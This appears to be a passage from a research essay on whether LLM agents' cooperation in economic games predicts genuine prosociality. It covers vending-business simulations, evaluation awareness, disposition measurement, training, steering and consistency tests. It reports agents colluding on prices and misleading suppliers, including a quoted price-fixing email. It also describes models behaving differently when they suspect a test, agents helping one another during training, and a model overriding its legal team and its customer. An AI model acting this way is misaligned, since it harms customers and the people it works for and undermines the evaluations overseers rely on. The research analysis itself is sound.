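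A supplier or customer might have found this agent unreliable, but the failure began with a mistake about deliveries, so it isn't evidence of how the agent valued anyone else's interests. Cooperation in games could therefore correlate with success in such a business just because some models keep better track of things.

Later simulations put several agents in the same market. *CoffeeBench* (2026) describes Vending-Bench Arena, in which vending agents compete, and cites reports by Andon Labs and Anthropic of agents that fixed prices or misled suppliers in business simulations. It adds that most studies of bad behaviour place one agent in a scripted environment, so they cannot reveal problems, such as collusion, that arise only between agents.

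*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examines the emails that competing vending agents send one another. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to a rival run by Gemini 3 Pro that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and offered to share supplier contacts. In its reasoning, it planned to contact the rival about prices before checking its own balance.

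This email looks like cooperation from the rival's side and like a conspiracy from the customer's. Suppose that each item costs the sellers $1 and that 100 customers buy one a day. If both sellers charge the same price, they split the customers evenly. If one charges $2.00 and the other $2.50, the cheaper seller gets 80 of them. Daily profits in dollars, with A's first, are then

| | B charges $2.50 | B charges $2.00 |
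|---|---|---|
| **A charges $2.50** | 75, 75 | 30, 80 |
| **A charges $2.00** | 80, 30 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating means keeping the price high. When both sellers cooperate, together they earn $50 a day more, and their customers pay $50 a day more. A researcher who recorded only the sellers' moves would give the price-fixers a perfect score for cooperation. So even if play in the prisoner's dilemma accurately predicted conduct in markets, a high cooperation rate might predict harm to the public.

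The same version of Claude cooperated in more than half of the final rounds in Affonso's dilemmas, where a self-interested player would have defected. This does not establish that the email came from the same tendency. The researchers chose the email as an example of explicit collusion, and a single example cannot show whether models that cooperate more in dilemmas also propose more price-fixing. Agents in a vending simulation could also collude out of self-interest, since higher prices can raise their own profits.

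Lies are easier to check in simulated businesses than in most games that involve lying, because the software records what actually happened. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* uses a language model to pick out each email's factual claims about identity, prices, cash, stock and past actions, so that the researchers can check them against the simulator. Claims about cash needed separate treatment because an agent's balance changes during the day, so comparing an honest statement with a single recorded figure often made it look false.

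Yet a simulated business is still a test, and the agent usually has to maximise profit, much as CoopEval's players had to maximise their points. Similar behaviour in both could come from obeying that goal, and would then reveal little about how an agent with a different job would behave.

People have occasionally discovered by accident how agents behave outside such tests. Perrault and Wilder cite incidents in which OpenAI agents helped one another during training runs. In the experiment, however, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly took the credits for itself when told in the prompt that it was in an evaluation. This is only weak evidence that the experiment would have predicted the agents' conduct in the incidents poorly, because the tasks were different and the models may have been too.

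### Measuring prediction across models

A researcher could compare, say, ten models' willingness to share in a dilemma with their willingness to correct a billing error in a customer's favour. Noise would be less of a problem than with people, because each model can repeat each task hundreds of times, but there would be few models to compare. With ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and with five it must reach about 0.88. With 25, the number in Affonso's study, the threshold is still roughly 0.4. Models from the same company may also behave alike because they share training data, which would make the effective sample smaller.

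Repeating a task doesn't remove errors that come from its wording, either. If a bulleted list makes a model defect, a thousand runs with the same list will give a precise estimate of the wrong tendency. The equivalent of recording people's behaviour for 14 days would be to vary the job, the employer's instructions and the other parties, then average the results.

### When a model recognises a test

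People who play these games in a laboratory know that they are in an experiment, but a language model usually has to infer it. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that large language models often have evaluation awareness, meaning they recognize that they are probably being tested. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which doubts that simple games can predict real conduct, considers evaluation awareness an especially serious problem in simulations that don't resemble agents' current work.

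Perrault and Wilder measured how often models referred to an evaluation, a simulation or an artificial scenario when placed in their imaginary platform, where instances earn credits to stay running. They had GPT-5.6 Sol look for these references in 400 responses from each model. When they checked 50 of its judgements by hand, they agreed with 95%.

| Model | Ordinary version | Choices made public | Told that it is an evaluation |
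|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 5% | 29% |

GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in only 4 of its 400 responses across all three versions. These figures understate the models' awareness, since fewer than half of GLM's responses mentioned the evaluation even in the last column's version, where the prompt told the model it was in one. The researchers could read GLM's full reasoning but only summaries of the other two models' reasoning, so the table can't show that GLM was the most suspicious of being evaluated.

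A rough correction can account for suspicions the models didn't mention. Suppose GLM always knew it was in an evaluation when this was stated in the prompt, and that it mentions such a belief 46% of the time. Its 19% mention rate in the ordinary version would then imply that it suspected a test in about 41% of cases. The same calculation gives about 14% for Fable. The true figures could be higher, since a model is more likely to mention something already raised in the prompt. They could also be lower, because the count included responses in which the model considered the possibility of a test but rejected it.

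Suspicion can push cooperation in either direction. A model that thinks it is in a safety test may cooperate to look trustworthy, and one that thinks it is in a test of strategic skill may defect to get the best score. Let *q* be the share of games in which a model suspects a test, *y* its cooperation rate in those games, and *x* its rate in the others. The experimenter observes

*c* = *q* · *y* + (1 − *q*) · *x*

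Suppose a model cooperates in 70% of games (*c*) and suspects a test in 40% of them (*q*). If it cooperates 95% of the time when it suspects a test, it cooperates only about 53% of the time when it doesn't (*x*). If it cooperates 40% of the time when it suspects one, *x* is 90%. The observed rate could therefore considerably overstate or understate how cooperative the model is when it doesn't suspect a test.

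In the experiment, GLM and Sol became less cooperative when the prompt told them about the evaluation. The prompt also told them that success meant earning a high average number of credits, so they may have been responding to that goal rather than to the knowledge that they were being evaluated. Separating the two explanations would require a prompt that announced an evaluation without naming a measure of success. GLM also mentioned testing in 27% of responses when its choices were public, compared with 19% when they were not. This fits the suspicion that it takes publicity as a hint about what the experimenters want, but with roughly 130 responses per version, the difference could be due to chance.

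### Doing what the situation seems to ask for

The sceptical interpretation is that a model in a test tries to please the tester. Psychologists have long had the same worry about people. Levitt and List quote a 1908 description of experimental subjects showing "cheerful willingness to assist the investigator" by reporting whatever the investigator most wanted to find. A model trained further as an assistant has presumably been encouraged even more to give people what they seem to want. On this view, the model is generous to an imaginary partner because it guesses that the tester wants generosity, and it would stop if nobody seemed to be looking for it.

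Perrault and Wilder expect capable models to recognise their platform as a test, but they warn against dismissing the behaviour as "not real". Language models constantly infer from context what people expect of them, at work as well as in experiments. If a model treats a supplier fairly because it infers that its employer would want this, the supplier still gets fair treatment. The evidence from people also suggests that a game can predict conduct elsewhere even when players know it is a test. Participants in the last version of the donation game knew they were in an experiment, and their choices still predicted what they gave in the square.

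This is a good reason to take the behaviour seriously, but it doesn't make an abstract game a good test. A model that tends to do what seems expected will behave differently where the expectations differ. The same model might show restraint when a prompt describes a village sharing its fish and bargain hard when a purchasing manager gives it instructions about margins. To predict how it will treat suppliers, an experimenter would have to reproduce the instructions, messages and incentives of the purchasing job, much as the bucket and the earned money reproduced the street collection.

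That kind of realism would not be enough to expose a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. Such a model would pass if it found any evidence that the suppliers were imaginary, but it might treat real suppliers quite differently.

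## What would count as evidence of stable prosociality

A model that always treats suppliers fairly could have the same cooperation rate in a set of games as one that does so only when it suspects a test. To tell them apart, an experimenter must find out when each cooperates and what makes it stop. Some researchers therefore argue that a disposition is a pattern of responses to changing conditions, so an average score cannot capture it.

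### A disposition as a pattern of responses

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, compare the dispositions of AI systems to the fragility of a wine glass. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would probably break if something hit it hard enough, even if nothing ever does. They write a disposition as

*p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*)

which is the probability of a behaviour *v*, given the circumstances *π* and the properties of the system *θ*. The experimenter keeps the system the same, varies the circumstances, and records how the probability changes. The resulting curve is the measurement.

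An experimenter measures a capability by making the task harder, for example by adding digits to a sum, and measures a propensity by changing the incentives while keeping the difficulty the same. In a game, making the rules more complicated would test an agent's skill, while making the agent give up more to help would test its willingness to help.

A cooperation rate averaged over whatever games were convenient depends on the choice of games as well as on the agent. Voudouris and colleagues illustrate this problem with average scores by imagining someone with no theory of heat who tries to measure the temperature of a cup of tea. The person dips eight things into the tea, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five react, so the person reports a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to get a higher number, but a different choice of eight things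 could also raise it.

The experimenter also has to specify which system the result describes. A model may behave well only because of its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives it, much as a glass in a protective box may survive a fall while remaining fragile. Further training can also change the result. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on a fairly small set of examples substantially changed its estimated preferences. A finding about prosociality therefore applies only to the model version and instructions that were tested.

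### Ranges and rating scales

More of a tendency is not always better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* allows for this by giving each task a band of propensity levels, from *l* to *u*, within which an agent is likely to succeed:

*P*(success) = *A* · *σ*(*k*(*θ* − *l*)) · *σ*(*k*(*u* − *θ*))

Here *θ* is the agent's own level, *σ* is a function that rises from 0 to 1, *k* sets how steeply it rises, and *A* scales the highest probability to 1. An agent in the middle of the band succeeds every time, one at either edge about half the time, and one far outside it almost never. Suppose an agent that likes red must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red makes it fail, but if the blue pot holds $200, it fails only if its preference is strong.

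The researchers tested this model on colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge, but not on cooperativeness. Using tendencies as well as capabilities improved predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks for 10 of 12 models, but the average gain was only 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tendencies were also easy to change. When the system prompt specified how strongly a model should show a tendency, the correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of 48 cases.

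In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, which they rate from −3 to +3. An agent at −3 refuses to work with others even when its survival depends on it. An agent at 0 cooperates when this serves its assigned goal. An agent at +3 would open the airlock of a biological laboratory because another agent demanded its cooperation.

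One language model wrote the questions, and another judged which levels of cooperativeness would lead to the right answer. Its judgement was within one level of the intended range for 97.1% of the 420 cooperativeness questions. This shows that the questions fit the scale, but they have not yet been used to score an AI system.

The scale also defines the right answer by the agent's assigned goal. In one example, an agent has to maximise its efficiency and bonuses, and a partner that prefers the agent's shift asks to swap. Swapping would slow the agent by 5% and lose it a small bonus, so the right answer on this scale is to refuse. An agent that agrees counts as slightly too cooperative, yet giving up a small bonus for a partner without being told to is close to the definition of prosociality. A score of zero therefore means that the agent pursues its goal faithfully, and a researcher looking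 for prosociality should be interested in agents that score slightly above zero.

### If-then profiles in people

Psychologists had a similar problem with human personality, because someone who is friendly in one situation is often unfriendly in another. They usually averaged a person's behaviour over many situations. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, objected that this discards useful information, since an average doesn't help much in predicting what someone will do in a particular situation. They proposed that personality also consists of stable if-then patterns, such as a child becoming aggressive if an adult gives a warning but not if another child is friendly.

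Their evidence came from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded behaviour in five kinds of situation, such as being teased by another child or praised by an adult. The researchers compared each child's verbal aggression in each situation with the average for that situation. They did this separately for two sets of observations, which gave each child two profiles. If a child's departures from the average were only noise, the two profiles should not resemble each other.

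One child was far more aggressive than the others after an adult warned them, but less aggressive than the others when another child approached in a friendly way. The correlation between this child's two profiles was 0.89, and for another child it was 0.49. Mischel and Shoda present these two children as illustrations, so the figures don't show how stable a typical child's profile was.

On this account, an agent that helps strangers but refuses to help cheaters can have a single stable disposition. But stability alone does not show prosociality, because a model that cooperates when its instructions are in a paragraph and defects when they are in a list also has a stable if-then profile. The profile is evidence of prosociality only if the conditions that change the agent's behaviour would matter to someone who cares about the partner, as the size of the partner's gain would.

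### Six requirements

The table sets out a standard based on these ideas and on the experiments that separate concern for others from self-interest, habit and error.

| Requirement | Test | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The agent understands the game and pursues the points | Offer it more or fewer points when the choice affects nobody else | Confusion, or indifference to the points |
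| It helps when help is costly, unseen and unrepaid | Use a private final move with a partner it will not meet again | Self-interest or a wish for approval |
| It helps less as the cost rises | Raise the cost in steps | A fixed rule |
| It stops when help benefits nobody | Reduce the partner's gain to zero | Habit |
| The pattern survives rewording, new partners and retesting | Repeat the test with each of these changes | Sensitivity to irrelevant details |
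| The pattern predicts conduct in an untested setting | Record a prediction, then run a different kind of task | A tendency limited to the original games |

The agent must first be shown to care about points. If it doesn't, it loses nothing by giving them away, so its gifts are weak evidence of prosociality. When an agent that reliably takes 10 points over 5 with nobody else involved gives away 5 points, it is at least sacrificing something it otherwise pursues.

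Helping should decline as its cost rises, rather than repeatedly rising and falling. The decline can be abrupt, since an agent that always helps at a cost of up to 8 points and never above that has a clear preference. Economists' consistency test can serve as a further check.

### Two invented agents

Suppose two agents, X and Y, can each give a partner 20 points at some cost to themselves. The partner has no later move, so it can't return the favour. The experimenter tries five costs, telling the agents in half the trials that an evaluator will see their choice and in the other half that nobody will. The table gives invented results for how often each agent helps.

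| Cost | X, observed | X, private | Y, observed | Y, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 96% | 99% | 5% |
| 6 | 83% | 83% | 97% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 14 | 17% | 17% | 93% | 5% |
| 18 | 4% | 4% | 91% | 5% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 95% | 5% |

Each agent helps in half of all trials, so average cooperation would make them look equally generous. But X's choices depend on how much it would lose by helping, regardless of whether it is observed, while Y's depend mostly on whether it is observed. An experimenter who used only observed trials would conclude that Y was nearly twice as cooperative as X.

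X's choices fit the formula

*P*(help) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.4 · *c* − 0.2 · *b*))

where *c* is the cost to X and *b* is the partner's gain. X gives each of its partner's points half the weight of one of its own, so it is equally likely to help or refuse when the cost is 10 and the gain is 20.

The formula also predicts behavior in conditions outside the table. If the partner gains nothing and the helper loses 6 points, X should help only about 8% of the time. If X does so, and Y still helps 90% of the time when observed, then Y seems to have a habit of looking helpful whether or not anyone benefits.

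The experimenter could next put X in a simulated purchasing job, where correcting a supplier's mistake would lower X's score by 12 points and save the supplier 40. The formula predicts that X will correct the mistake about 96% of the time, even in private. If X does so with several wordings of the job, the formula applies beyond the original game. If X corrects the mistake only 20% of the time, it may still have a stable preference in the game, but that preference doesn't carry over to purchasing.

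Even if X passes, one weakness remains, because a model that assumes someone always reads its output could produce the same results without ever making a choice it considered private.

### Whether trained cooperation carries over

Training experiments help test transfer because the researchers know exactly what they rewarded. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small Gemma model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One version's reward was the sum of both players' points. Another lost 3 points of reward whenever it defected against a partner that had just cooperated. The researchers then tested the models on four other two-player games, with new labels for the moves.

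The model that had learned from the penalty almost never broke its rule in the new games. The model trained on joint points cooperated almost every time in all of them, including a game where the players sometimes had to defect to get the highest joint total. It had apparently learned to cooperate whether or not this raised the total, so it would fail the requirement to stop helping when help benefits nobody.

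The labels raise further doubts. In training, "action1" meant cooperate and "action2" meant defect. In the new games, "action3" meant cooperate and "action4" meant defect, so a model that always chose the lower number would have appeared to carry its cooperation over. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two training labels, the model's behaviour changed, which suggests that its choices were partly tied to the labels. *MoralReason* (2025) also objects that the new games were too similar to the training game to prove that the moral principle generalises.

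Another approach is to train an agent to reciprocate. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, first found that ordinary reinforcement learning on an agent's own points made several open models greedy. They then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, where an advantage is how much better a move turned out than expected. In simplified form, the method reinforces a move in proportion to

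*A*(own) + *β* · *H* · *A*(partner)

where *H* summarises the agent's own recent advantages and *β* sets how much the partner's advantage matters. If the agent has been doing well, *H* is positive and training favours moves that also benefit the partner. If it has been doing badly, *H* is negative and training favours moves that hurt the partner.

Piche and colleagues tested the trained agents in a game where two players divide items that they value differently. The agents averaged 109.8 points with one another, compared with 82.5 for two players who always demanded everything. Against one such greedy player, they earned 82.0 and it earned 86.5. With a partner that always cooperated, they earned 134.0 and the partner earned 102.7. Full cooperation would have earned each player about 128 by the researchers' figures, so the agents gained roughly 6 points while a partner that would never retaliate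 lost 25. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, which may explain part of this gap.

Reciprocity is useful in an agent that deals with strangers, but it is not evidence of prosociality, because the agent may help only partners that can reward or punish it.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for the causes of generosity in a model's internal activity. In a method called steering, they find a pattern of activity associated with a trait such as altruism, then strengthen or weaken it while the model makes a choice. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that strengthening an altruism pattern raised a model's average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55, more than half of what it had. Under very strong steering, the model also sometimes made choices that contradicted its stated reasoning, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

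Such a result shows that the pattern can make the model generous, but the model may normally give for some other reason. Researchers can test this by replacing the activity and seeing whether the giving stops. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that copy a model's activity under a selfish prompt into a run with a generous prompt, and vice versa. As controls, the researchers also applied the difference between generous and selfish activity while the model made choices about risk and delay and solved numerical puzzles that involve no other person. If a pattern changed the model's answers to the puzzles as much as its gifts, it would not be specific to concern for others.

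Voudouris and colleagues point out that one can measure a disposition without explaining its mechanism, just as one can measure how easily glass breaks without knowing why. This is true if the aim is only to predict behaviour in conditions like those tested. Internal evidence could add most where two explanations predict the same behaviour. With X, for example, researchers could look for an internal pattern that is active when X treats a trial as observed. If the pattern were just as active in trials that X had been told were private, those trials would not count as unseen.

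### Whether any agent could pass

One could object that the standard is too strict, because people's choices in one game correlate only weakly with their choices in another, and current AI agents fail even simpler tests of consistency. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models three simulated jobs, each with a dilemma that had two defensible answers. The agent had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak without waiting for approval, whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and how much to tell a customer about a data policy.

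The researchers wrote each dilemma in five ways and raised the stakes in five steps. They tested whether a model's choices stayed the same under rewording, moved in one direction as the stakes rose, and were more consistent than a coin toss. They also tested whether the model chose an option after learning that it was better for everyone involved. No model did well on all four measures in all three jobs. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone could change the rate of choosing an action by more than 50 percentage points. The largest change for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 99 points.

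Libert and colleagues' results are less bleak than their conclusion that these agents may not yet be consistent enough for the idea of alignment to apply to them. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and job, choices moved almost entirely in one direction as the stakes rose or didn't move at all. Claude recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, as one would hope. Llama 3.3 had an almost perfect overall score for the chemical leak but only 0.36 out of 1 for the data policy, so a model can evidently meet demanding requirements in one setting and fail them in another.

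This suggests using the standard to limit a claim rather than to pass or fail each agent. A researcher might report that a model gives up as many as 10 points to help strangers in one family of games, with a certain system prompt and across 20 wordings. That would be useful evidence even if the model failed elsewhere. But the requirement about rewording should stay strict, because users will not all phrase their requests as the researcher did.

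A developer could also train a model to pass the tests. Libert and colleagues warn that rewarding consistency might teach models to follow rigid rules, and they recommend using their measures only for evaluation. For the same reason, the final prediction should concern a setting that played no part in the model's training.

### Help that is exploitable or unwanted

Another objection is that unconditional helpers may be easy to exploit. Backmann and colleagues cite earlier findings that moral constraints can make models more cooperative but also easier for selfish agents to exploit. Piche and colleagues found the same problem in a game where two players send messages and then divide coins. Agents trained to maximize their joint score earned 49.9 points each when playing one another, but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6.

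Others can exploit an agent's gullibility as well as its kindness. In the same game, each player's hand in rock-paper-scissors determines how much the coins are worth to them. One greedy agent held scissors against GPT-OSS-120B's rock, told it that scissors beats rock, and argued that it should therefore get more of the coins. GPT-OSS-120B, using little reasoning, accepted such claims. It needed to check the rules, and being less generous in general would have been a poor substitute.

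To meet the standard, an agent must help someone who can't repay it. It may still stop helping a partner that has cheated it, because that is a different condition in an if-then profile.

Help can also be unwanted. In the data-policy job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored openness so strongly that it insisted on giving a customer details from the company's documents, even after the legal team had said the documents contained errors and the customer had said they would rather read the policy online. Counting disclosures would make Claude look very helpful here, but its answer was worse for everyone.

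Finally, an agent at work usually spends somebody else's money. If a purchasing agent pays a struggling supplier more than it has to, the employer bears the cost and may reasonably object. An experimenter can separate what the agent gives up from what its employer gives up by giving the agent a resource of its own, such as computing time for a task it tends to choose, alongside the employer's budget. An agent that gives up its own computing time to help the supplier, but asks before spending the employer's money, would provide better evidence of prosociality than one that is generous with both.
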